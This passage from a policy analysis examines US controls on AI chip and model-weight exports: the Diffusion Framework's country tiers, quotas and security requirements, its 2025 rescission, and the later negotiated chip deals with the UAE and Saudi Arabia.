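The total included chips owned by the operator's parent companies and subsidiaries. An American operator with a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Brazil. To use its full middle-tier allowance, it would need data centres in at least four of those countries. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for this kind of location requirement in US export rules.

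The middle-tier country would gain data centres and nearby computing power, but a foreign company would still own the chips. According to BIS, the country's quota would be unaffected. If the operator lacked validated status and bought the chips under ordinary licences, they would count against the quota.

### Security, audits and reports

Both kinds of validated end user had to follow a long set of guidelines on ownership, security and use. These guidelines were the rule's test of a facility's security standing.

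BIS first looked at the company's connections. An applicant could not have ties to military or intelligence bodies of concern, including joint research. It had to disclose Chinese investors, except those with very small stakes in companies listed on first-tier stock exchanges, and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or network equipment from third-tier companies. It also needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so.

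The data centre had to meet the security controls of FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Server areas could not have windows. The company needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. It also had to detect tampering, plan for an attempted seizure of the chips, and track them from shipment to disposal. BIS barred unescorted access by people who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

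Some requirements protected a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can use them to run the model. A company holding the weights of a controlled model had to store them on dedicated machines and limit how much data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow function, such as answering users' prompts. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second.

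An outside assessor accredited by the US government's FedRAMP office had to confirm each year that the data centre met the main security controls, and the company had to make the result available to BIS. This assessment is stronger evidence than a buyer's signature on a certificate. BIS gave the host government no part in these checks.

The company had to report twice a year on its inventory of chips and when it received them. National validated end users also had to list their customers. Companies had to keep records for five years and allow on-site inspections by BIS, which could revoke a company's status for failing to comply.

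Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times", how long a machine takes to answer a message from a secure server nearby. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the machine is at most about 200 kilometres away. This test can show that someone has moved a chip abroad, but not who is using it over the internet.

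When they applied, companies had to commit to the most expensive requirements, which covered data-centre security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. They had until 15 January 2026 to meet them.

### The control on model weights

A country without chips could still benefit from them if a company sent it a finished model. The Framework therefore also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, which BIS had not controlled before. The control initially applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations.

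The controls on model weights had two large exemptions. BIS did not control the weights of any model that its developer had published for others to download. It also did not control the weights of a closed model that was less capable than the best published one, even if training the closed model took more than 10^26 operations. The threshold for control would therefore rise whenever a developer released a stronger open model. A company unsure about its own model could ask BIS to classify it.

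For the remaining models, exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country. BIS would presume denial for users from outside the first tier. Developers from the first tier could use an exception to store their own weights in the middle tier if the data centre met the three sets of security requirements with the later deadline. These developers could also let customers in Poland or India use a model over the internet, because the customers would receive only its answers.

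BIS extended the control to weights produced abroad, reasoning that the chips used to train them fell under US rules. A developer that trained a model on H100s in Warsaw would need US permission to export its weights from Poland if the model was above the threshold. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would learn of this claim, or accept it if they did.

Validated end users also needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model in a middle-tier country, or to rent out their chips to a company from outside the first tier for that purpose. They could run models there without permission, and could fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training.

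### A Polish company wants 60,000 H100s

Suppose in the second quarter of 2025 a Polish cloud company with no Chinese investors wanted 60,000 H100s for a data centre near Warsaw. At 15,825 TPP each, the chips total 949.5 million TPP. The table assumes everyone had to follow the Framework.

| Route | Most H100s available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | About 1,700 a year | Fails |
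| Poland's basic quota | About 49,900 for the whole country until the end of 2027 | Fails |
| Poland's enlarged quota | Up to about 99,800 for the whole country | Succeeds if the increase is large enough and other buyers leave room |
| National validated end user | 60,000 in that quarter | Succeeds |
| Hosting a universal validated end user | 7 per cent of the operator's total | Succeeds with a very large operator, but the Polish company only rents the chips |

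Neither Poland's quota nor the small-order exception would get the company to 60,000 chips, even combined. If it got the entire quota and used the exception in all three years, it would have only about 55,000, and no other Polish company could get a licence for any chips.

The company's order would fit within an enlarged quota if the Polish government gave Washington assurances and BIS raised the quota by just over 20 per cent. The exporter would then apply for a licence with the company's purchase order. Even if BIS doubled the quota, the order would leave only about 39,800 H100s for all other licensed buyers in Poland until 2028. The Polish government might well have objected to one company taking so much.

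National validated status would suit the company better, because its chips would not use up any of the quota. It would have to:

- apply to BIS with details of its ownership, suppliers and current and potential customers;
- commit to the guidelines, and get written assurances from any other business involved, such as the owner of the building;
- explain how it would verify that the chips stayed in Poland;
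- pass the annual security assessment and send BIS its reports twice a year.

Any other company operating the chips would need its own approval. The Polish government would need to keep an arrangement with the United States in force. The order equals the cap for that quarter. The company could have received only 40,000 chips a quarter earlier, but 100,000 by the end of the year.

To have the chips hosted instead, the company would need an operator that owned the equivalent of at least 857,000 H100s, since 60,000 is 7 per cent of that number. Only a few of the largest technology companies could have qualified. The operator would deal with BIS and meet the security requirements, and the Polish company would sign a rental contract. The guidelines did not require an existing arrangement with the Polish government for this route, but the operator might lose its permission to work in Poland if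 the US and Polish governments made one and later ended it.

The choice of route would also affect what the company could do with the chips. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 60,000 H100s could perform the 10^26 operations needed to train a model at the threshold in about seven weeks. As a validated end user, the company would need BIS's permission to train a controlled model in Poland, and a universal validated end user would need permission to rent it chips for the same purpose. The quota provisions contained no such requirement. As written, they would have allowed a company with an ordinary licence to train the model and keep it in Poland, unless BIS had added a condition to the licence.

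## What the tiers certified and why they were withdrawn

The Polish company's difficulties all came from Poland's place in the middle tier. A German company with the same guards and customers would only have had to sign a certificate. Whether that difference was fair depends on what BIS knew about the two governments, and it published very little on that.

BIS gave two grounds for putting a country in the first tier, both quoted by Gibson Dunn. The country's government had to have "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies" and created "ecosystems that will enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models" in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States. The White House fact sheet issued with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), similarly described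 the 18 partners as having "robust technology protection regimes".

The first ground concerns a country's export-control standing. The second is closer to alliance and is much harder to test. A government can cite customs seizures as evidence of enforcement, but it is unclear what it could measure to show that its companies use AI in the common interest. Neither ground concerns how well a country regulates the risks of AI.

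According to Gibson Dunn, the US government believed that the middle-tier countries all had yet to adopt the kinds of controls on AI chips and computing power that the United States and its first-tier partners had. This may have been true of many of them, but BIS's older lists ranked countries differently. They put Poland, Portugal and Greece in Country Group A:5 and Taiwan one step below, in A:6, whereas the Framework ranked Taiwan above all three. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which is a good reason to favour it, but a different one from careful export control. NATO membership does not explain the first tier either, since Poland, a member, was left out and Ireland, which is not a member, was included.

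### Comparing the tiers with a real certification

The FAA's aviation ratings are a fair comparison because they also rely on a single US agency to judge a foreign government's work. The table also includes validated end user status, which the same rule offered to individual companies.

| | FAA rating of an aviation regulator | Country tiers | Validated end user status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | ICAO standards and a checklist | Two general grounds | Detailed security guidelines |
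| Named assessor | FAA | None for placing countries | BIS and other agencies, with accredited outside assessors |
| Evidence from the party assessed | Interviews and records, usually over a week | None required | Application, annual assessment and regular reports |
| Stated consequence | No new US services in Category 2 | Yes, down to the number of chips | Yes, down to the number of chips |
| Route to promotion | Reassessment on request | None into the first tier | Open to any company from outside the third tier |

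The tiers meet only one of the five conditions in full. BIS specified exactly what a country's placement meant, but in the text archived by AGORA, the first tier is only a list of names. BIS was to review the quotas every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but the text assigned nobody to review the list.

People with opposite views of the rule noticed the missing standard. In PISM (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs called the first-tier classification unclear and questioned why it left out many EU countries, Israel and Switzerland. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wanted stronger controls. In FDD (2025), a public comment to BIS, it asked the agency to define what a country must do to show its commitment to US foreign policy interests. It thought this would make the requirements clearer to allies who wanted more computing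 power.

According to the White House, a middle-tier government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. Clean energy has no bearing on whether someone will smuggle a server to China, so the agreement was partly a bargain over other American interests. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, compared the three tiers to first class, coach and no ticket. Even a doubled quota left a country in the middle tier, and BIS did not say what the country would have to do to reach the top one.

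Polish officials had no list of findings like the one the FAA gave Thailand. They could have hired more export inspectors, but they would not have known whether BIS thought Poland had too few.

The rule did have most of the features of a certification for companies, but BIS could impose further requirements on a national validated end user depending on the national security and foreign policy risks of the place where that company operated. Two companies with equally secure buildings might have faced different conditions, and BIS did not explain in the rule how it would assess those places.

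### The European Union as a check

The European Union provides a way to test whether AI oversight standing influenced the tiers, because all 27 members are subject to the same AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on developers and users according to risk. The members were nonetheless spread across all three tiers. Ten were in the first tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) named the other 17, of which 16 were in the middle tier and Cyprus was in the third.

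Being subject to the AI Act was therefore not enough to put a country in the first tier. A comparable general AI law was not required either, since the United Kingdom and Taiwan were in that tier without one in January 2025. The United States also had no such law.

The comparison does not rule out that BIS considered how well each country would enforce the Act. National authorities do much of the enforcement, and some will do it better than others. But in January 2025 there was almost no enforcement to compare, because the Act's first bans applied only from 2 February and governments had until August to appoint their authorities. BIS could at most have guessed which regulators would enforce the Act well.

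Export-control standing is harder to dismiss as an explanation. EU members also share a regulation on exports of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, but national authorities issue the licences and investigate violations. They had been doing this for years, so BIS could have found real differences between them, but it published none. According to an undated statement by the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Latvia and the other EU members had added AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to their export control list. This was a measure against diversion, at least on paper, but it did not distinguish Latvia from Germany.

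BIS came closest to assessing AI oversight in a condition it set for companies. A validated end user had to ensure that nobody used its chips for censorship, arbitrary surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. This made the company responsible, even in a country whose government might be ordering the surveillance.

### Objections from companies and governments

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia complained that officials had drafted its more than 200 pages in secret, that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers, and that it would make American companies less competitive without making the country safer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, also objected (eeNews Europe, *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*).

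The complaint about gaming hardware was weak, because BIS had widened an existing licence exception so that, in every country outside the third tier, it covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The complaint about secrecy was stronger, because BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS delayed most compliance by 120 days and invited comments in the meantime, but it had already published the list of favoured countries, so a government that thought it had been misjudged could only ask BIS to change the decision.

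Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February that customers in middle-tier countries would worry about their supply of American technology and turn to China. Both companies stood to lose sales, or the freedom to build where they liked, so their forecasts should be discounted somewhat. The argument also depends on whether China had good chips to sell. The main alternative was Huawei's Ascend processors. Users had reportedly complained about the connections between these chips, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. A buyer who switched in 2025 would have ended up with much worse hardware. But three years of quotas would have given Huawei time to improve and its customers a reason to wait.

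The European Commission objected on different grounds. Its technology chief and trade commissioner called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They argued that unlimited chip sales to the EU were in America's own interest, and pointed to close cooperation on security. They did not discuss how well the 17 countries controlled re-exports. If BIS had found serious weaknesses in some of those countries' controls, good relations and large orders would not have addressed them.

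Members of the European Parliament made a better argument in a question to the Commission, complaining that the rule divided the single market and jeopardised the EU's common approach to AI. Goods travel from Germany to Poland without customs inspection, so a smuggler who feared German export officials could buy servers in Berlin, drive them to Warsaw and ship them out from there. A German buyer who passed chips to a Polish company without permission would have broken the Framework's conditions, but BIS would have had to discover the transfer. This weakens the case for treating neighbouring EU members so differently, though it could equally justify stricter terms for all of them.

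The trade association for European technology companies, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), made much the same case as the Commission, protesting that BIS was treating EU members and NATO allies unequally. EU authorities and AI developers also feared losing the chance to train models on European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). The EU funds these machines jointly, and companies and researchers from many member states use them, so a limit on one host country could affect users in others.

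PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) predicted that the limits would have no noticeable short-term effect on Poland, but warned that they could later hold back the development of advanced models and the country's digital strategy for 2035. This seems about right, because a quota of about 49,900 H100s would have been ample for most Polish companies in 2025. The limit would have mattered once a company wanted to build on the scale of the largest developers, and investors might have stayed away before then.

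### The case for the Framework

The White House defended the rule as a way to supply partners while preventing smuggling, closing loopholes and raising security standards. It also noted that small orders would need no licence and that approved companies would not have to apply for every shipment. These measures would have made buying chips easier for some buyers in countries where licences were already required, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Swiss and Polish buyers would have faced a new licence requirement, which the measures only softened.

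Gibson Dunn reported that BIS had found Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. The headquarters rule had prohibited such sales since 2023, but an exporter who did not know who owned the buyer could still ship the chips. A worldwide licence requirement would let US officials see most large orders before they shipped, but every honest buyer outside the first tier would also have to go through the licensing process or qualify for an exception.

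BIS also argued on its public information page for the rule that a three-year plan gave companies predictability while limiting the unchecked spread of the largest clusters and the most advanced models. But that predictability depended on the plan lasting, and BIS had issued it a week before a change of president.

A fixed quota also limits the harm from a wrong rating, which matters when an assessor knows little about a country. If BIS misjudges a government that lets every ordinary licensed shipment through to China, the loss under a quota is at most about 49,900 H100s over three years, plus whatever buyers obtain by other routes. Without a quota, the loss could be several times that before anyone notices. The drawback is that a country with excellent controls gets the same quota as one with none, so it has less reason to pay for them.

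Gibson Dunn saw the security requirements as a longer-term way to encourage middle-tier governments to treat China as the United States did, and eventually to adopt American security and computing standards. For that to work, governments needed to know which changes would earn them more chips. The AI developer Anthropic, which supported the Framework, proposed in April 2025 that middle-tier countries with strong data-centre security should be able to get more chips through agreements with the US government. FDD's request for defined requirements would also have helped governments know what to change. Both Anthropic and FDD wanted to keep the tiers but make better treatment easier to earn.

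BIS could also have kept the security requirements and dropped the quotas. A company in Warsaw that met the requirements could then have bought as many chips as it could afford. This would have removed the main complaint of middle-tier buyers while keeping the best evidence the rule would have produced. It would not have satisfied officials who wanted the largest clusters to be in the United States and a few close partners, however secure clusters elsewhere were.

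### The announcement of May 2025

Donald Trump took office on 20 January, a week after BIS published the Framework, and it was unclear whether his administration would drop it. At the end of January, Gibson Dunn noted that an executive order allowed the Commerce Department to postpone the rule, but that the new president had also called for finding and closing loopholes in export controls. The firm expected enough of the Framework to survive that it thought companies should start preparing.

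BIS announced on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. The bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it. In the announcement, BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

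That complaint was accurate for countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel, whose buyers had previously needed no licence. It was less accurate for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had needed licences since 2023 and for which the Framework added a quota. BIS objected that ranking these countries harmed diplomatic relations with them. It did not claim to have reassessed any of them and found their export controls better than the previous administration had thought.

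Kessler promised to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, according to Capacity Media. Access therefore continued to depend on trust, and BIS had still not explained how a country could qualify as trusted. The administration planned to negotiate access country by country.

In the meantime, BIS announced no changes to the older controls, and exporters still needed licences for most of the Middle East, for China, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A Polish buyer could now order 60,000 H100s without a licence, but a Saudi buyer still needed one, although no quota applied.

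### Guidance for companies

BIS issued three documents with the announcement, all aimed at companies. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) listed them as a policy statement on training AI models, guidance on preventing diversion, and guidance on Chinese chips.

The policy statement dealt with remote use of chips. If a company supplied chips to a data centre that trained models for customers headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, BIS would treat this as a red flag that the work might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If a foreign company trained a model for such customers that could support those uses, the US could add the company to the Entity List, its list of parties to which exports are restricted. The policy statement was narrower than the Framework's limits on training the most advanced models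 for outside customers, which applied regardless of purpose.

The guidance on diversion advised companies how to check customers and recognise suspicious orders. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) concluded that companies would have to do more checking, even as trade opened up with countries the Framework would have restricted. The local government was still responsible for searching warehouses and prosecuting smugglers, and the three documents set no standard for how well it had to do either.

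The guidance on Chinese chips applied General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule that forbids companies to deal in goods they know were made or supplied in violation of US export controls. BIS believed that Huawei had probably needed US permission to have its Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips made, and might not have had it. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), anyone using the chips therefore risked breaking US law, even outside the United States. The guidance warned of this risk and advised companies to confirm with suppliers that they had the necessary permission. Capacity Media went further than the guidance, reporting that BIS meant to treat any use of Ascend chips, anywhere in the world, as a violation.

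This guidance made buying from China less attractive to middle-tier governments that had threatened or been tempted to do so. At the same time, BIS was removing the quotas that might have pushed them to buy there.

### A rule that nobody enforced

BIS promised to publish a formal repeal and then a replacement. Until the repeal, the Framework stayed in the regulations, including its first-tier list, even though the government had rejected the ranking and announced that officials would not apply the Framework. This was awkward for companies, because an agency can change its enforcement policy more easily than a regulation.

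The uncertainty lasted eighteen months, until BIS removed the tiers and quotas through the rule of 19 November 2026. The Vanguard USA reported that BIS acknowledged in the rule that the Framework "has never been enforced". There is therefore no record of a middle-tier government improving its export controls to earn a larger quota, or of a company passing the Framework's full security assessment. The forecasts that buyers would turn to Huawei were never tested either.

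## Access by negotiation, May 2025 to July 2026

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced it was dropping the tiers, Donald Trump unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a vast AI data-centre campus. Without the tiers, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could bargain with Washington directly. Fourteen months later, BIS moved the UAE into its most favoured Country Group but still required a licence for AI chip exports to most Emirati companies.

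### What the UAE promised

The two governments called their agreement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its first project was the campus, which would start with 1 gigawatt of power for data centres and grow to 5. The Emirati AI company G42 would build and operate it with American partners. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 5 gigawatts could power about 2.5 million chips.

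The governments published only an outline of their security commitments. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE would take stringent measures against diversion, the two countries would improve checks on who was renting the computers, and only large US cloud companies and approved cloud providers could use them. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) added that the first data centre would meet US security standards and that a joint working group would start monitoring progress within 30 days.

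The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, including strong protections against diversion, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This promise concerns export-control standing, because the UAE could keep it only by changing its own rules. But neither government named the regulations, set a date or explained how the United States would check compliance. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) noted the day after the unveiling that it was still unclear who could use the site's chips and for what.

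The financial promises were more definite. The UAE would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, in support of an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual output, and by October the UAE had not divided the sum into specific projects, according to a syndicated report, NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025).

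In return, the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. That yearly maximum is ten times the number of H100s that the Framework's basic quota would have allowed the UAE over three years, and each of the newer chips is much more powerful than an H100.

### Licences followed investment

BIS issued the first licences under the agreement in the autumn of 2025. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42. Microsoft said it had received its licences in September under "stringent" safeguards, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

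A US official told reporters that the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. NDTV reported that the UAE would match the value of the chips dollar for dollar, and that the timing of later licences would depend partly on its investment plans. The White House had described different terms, under which the UAE would match the size and power of its data centres with data centres in the United States. Since a data centre costs more than the chips inside it, the UAE could match the value of the chips and still invest too little to meet the White House's terms.

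The officials who described the licences did not attribute them to any improvement in Emirati export controls. The original plan had been to approve up to about 100,000 chips a year, and some in the administration felt that the United States had not got enough in return for raising the number to 500,000, particularly on matters concerning China. They also thought the May agreement lacked security conditions detailed enough for a country with close ties to Beijing.

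In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Nvidia's GB300 is newer than its B200, but even at the B200's TPP of about 36,000, each company's allotment comes to 1,260 million TPP (about 80,000 H100s), compared with the Framework's basic quota of 790 million for a whole country.

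According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was discussing with them and would monitor. These requirements tested the companies' standing on facility security and may have been demanding, but the department did not publish them, so other companies could not prepare to meet them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* addressed this problem in January 2026 by calling for a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf.

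### The Saudi terms were looser

Saudi Arabia also paired chips with investment. When Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025, the kingdom promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November, he raised the figure to almost $1 trillion, close to Saudi Arabia's annual GDP.

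During that visit the two governments signed a memorandum on AI that would give the kingdom access to American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025). They also made deals on fighter jets, tanks, nuclear energy and minerals. According to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), their foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership the next day, and the State Department said it covered the supply of advanced semiconductors.

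In May, the UAE had promised to align its national security regulations with those of the United States. The White House announced no such promise from Saudi Arabia, and it did not describe the Saudi investment as a match for chips or data centres, dollar for dollar or otherwise. Humain still received the same allotment as G42, which suggests that the promise to align regulations did not determine the number of chips, at least for the first allotment.

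The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* asked whether the governments had privately agreed to a longer export schedule, or whether Washington was keeping the first allotments small to preserve its leverage. The public announcements are consistent with either explanation.

### Two wider schemes with little to say about regulation

The administration also offered American AI to governments that had no such bilateral deal. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, 2025). Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, models and software for particular countries, and the US government helps promote and finance the ones it selects. The companies must follow US export rules, but the order set no regulatory standard for the buyer's government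 to meet.

Pax Silica, a declaration the State Department launched in December 2025, comes a little closer. Its signatories agree to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips, and to protect sensitive technology. These political commitments are general, and signatories neither submit to inspections nor receive a fixed supply of chips in return. The UAE joined, and its ambassador spoke of grounding AI in "trust and resilient global partnerships", according to the UAE Embassy. BIS did not mention Pax Silica among its reasons when it explained the UAE's upgrade six months later.

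### Chips for China without any trust in its government

By contrast, BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China involves no assurance from the importing government. Under the rule, BIS would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's computing power and faster memory, is within both limits, but the B200 is well above the TPP limit.

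To qualify, the exporter had to give BIS:

- evidence that American customers would not have to wait longer for chips, and that China and Macau would receive no more than half the computing power that US customers had received in the same product;
- confirmation that the chips were not for military or weapons use, including by remote users;
- a description of the buyer's physical security and of how it would check its customers;
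- a list of intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran;
- confirmation that an independent American laboratory would test chips from every shipment.

If the buyer rented out computing power, the exporter also had to verify that the buyer would not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

The laboratory was the only independent assessor. It could not have a financial stake in the deal or belong to a Chinese company, and it had to test the chips in the United States. But it tested only whether the chips were no faster than the exporter claimed. BIS relied mainly on the buyer's account of what happened to the chips after they reached Shenzhen. The exporter passed on that account, and BIS reserved the right to check. BIS made up for the missing assurances partly by limiting the speed and number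 of the chips.

The rule also kept BIS's presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. If BIS had cared only about how well the local government policed re-exports, an order from Kuala Lumpur should have had at least as good a chance.

### The draft of March 2026

Press reports in March 2026 described a draft US rule that would have set stricter conditions for larger chip purchases. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have faced the lightest requirements. Buyers in a middle band might have faced inspections. Orders of 200,000 or more would have required assurances from the buyer's government and investment in the United States.

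1,000 GB300s are equivalent to at least 2,300 H100s under the same conservative conversion, somewhat more than the Framework's annual allowance for small orders. The threshold of 200,000 is equivalent to at least 455,000 H100s, more than the Framework would have let a national validated end user reach in one country even in 2027. So the importing government would have become involved only in the largest projects.

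Lighter requirements for small orders make some sense, because such orders pose little risk and officials have limited time to negotiate with governments. But a buyer could try to split a large order among several companies, as under the Framework's small-order exception. The draft would also have turned part of the Gulf bargain into a general rule. A country with excellent export controls but no money to invest in American data centres might have failed to qualify for the largest orders, and could not have made up for that with better customs inspections.

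The size bands had not taken effect by the summer. On 10 July BIS wrote that it was enforcing the licence requirement for H100-class chips only for the older Country Groups and for companies under the headquarters rule, and it then made an exception for one country.

### The UAE moves to Country Group A:5

BIS issued the UAE's upgrade as a final rule, effective 10 July 2026, without first asking for public comments. Most of the reasons it gave in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) concerned defence and trade. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The UAE was also the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a major investor.

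BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. The White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023, so BIS was probably also counting promised investment, or shares and bonds.

BIS also discussed the UAE's export controls in more detail than it had those of any country in the Framework's first tier. It called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, including those that only pass through its ports. BIS has an export control officer in the country and works with local authorities to stop smuggling networks from exploiting the UAE's transport links. The officer can visit warehouses and judge whether local officials follow up a tip, so this arrangement is better evidence of enforcement than a signed agreement. But BIS published no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions, so outsiders cannot tell how often the cooperation succeeds.

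The upgrade covered much more than chips. BIS removed the UAE from the country groups for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons concerns. It lifted some restrictions on missile and drone work, and opened the Strategic Trade Authorization exception to the Emirati government and approved companies, which lets exporters send them certain military goods, satellites and equipment for oil production and nuclear power without a licence. BIS expected the whole rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, though a single application for AI chips can cover billions of dollars' worth.

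### Who could now receive chips without a licence

Membership of A:5 had previously been enough to remove the destination-based licence requirement for AI chips. BIS made an exception for the UAE, keeping the requirement unless the final recipient and every end user were on an approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for H100-class chips from 10 July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
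| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their subsidiaries | No |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati technology investor | Yes, with favourable review |
| State-owned companies and government contractors | Yes, unless BIS approves them |
| All other companies | Yes, unless BIS approves them |

Approval did not override the separate controls on particular users and uses, such as military intelligence.

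The law firm Akin noted on Mondaq that, in making these changes, BIS rewrote the licence requirement itself only for the less powerful chips in 3A090.b. For the more powerful ones, BIS left the Diffusion Framework's worldwide requirement in the regulations and explained in the introduction to the rule whom it would enforce that requirement against. Licence-free access to the most valuable chips therefore rested partly on a statement of enforcement policy.

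G42 and Core42 received approval for 270 days. If they did not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they would have to apply to stay on the list. BIS did not explain what becoming a US company would involve. Moving a headquarters to Delaware could make it easier for American courts and officials to reach the company's assets and records if it broke the rules, and BIS may have wanted this, but the move would not make a data centre in Abu Dhabi any more secure.

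Other companies could ask BIS for approval. The Commerce Secretary would decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which were to help review the Framework's quotas, had no stated role. BIS would consider US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. An analysis in the National Law Review called this process "undefined" because BIS cited a general provision on advisory opinions but gave no other guidance on what an applicant should submit. These arrangements applied from July until BIS rewrote its chip rules in November.

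### What BIS rated, and on what evidence

BIS formally decided to upgrade the UAE, but it was carrying out an agreement that the two governments had announced during a presidential visit. The bureau was therefore very unlikely to examine Emirati customs and then refuse the upgrade. By contrast, an FAA inspector can fail a foreign regulator because the FAA has not already promised that country's airlines new routes.

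Much of BIS's explanation for its ratings concerned military cooperation and investment, with export-control standing as a further reason. For companies, BIS would look at an applicant's record and capacity to comply, which is similar to rating facility security standing. It did not rate AI oversight. The Commerce Department had praised the UAE in 2025 for appointing the first minister for AI and for adopting a national AI strategy early, but these are efforts to promote AI and do not show whether an Emirati regulator could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

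The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the country's rating on its own experience in the UAE and on Emirati commitments. It published neither a checklist nor any findings. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match investment in US data centres. Crowell & Moring, in a note on Mondaq, described access to chips as subject to that promise. This condition may have been easier to enforce than the quality of export enforcement because it can be checked with simple arithmetic.

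The UAE gained a good deal in defence and industrial goods. For chips, the benefit went to the Emirati government and ten named companies, eight of them American. A private hospital in Dubai that wanted its own GB300s was little better off than before. BIS evidently trusted the Emirati government itself more than it trusted that government's oversight of everyone else in the country.

### The case for negotiating

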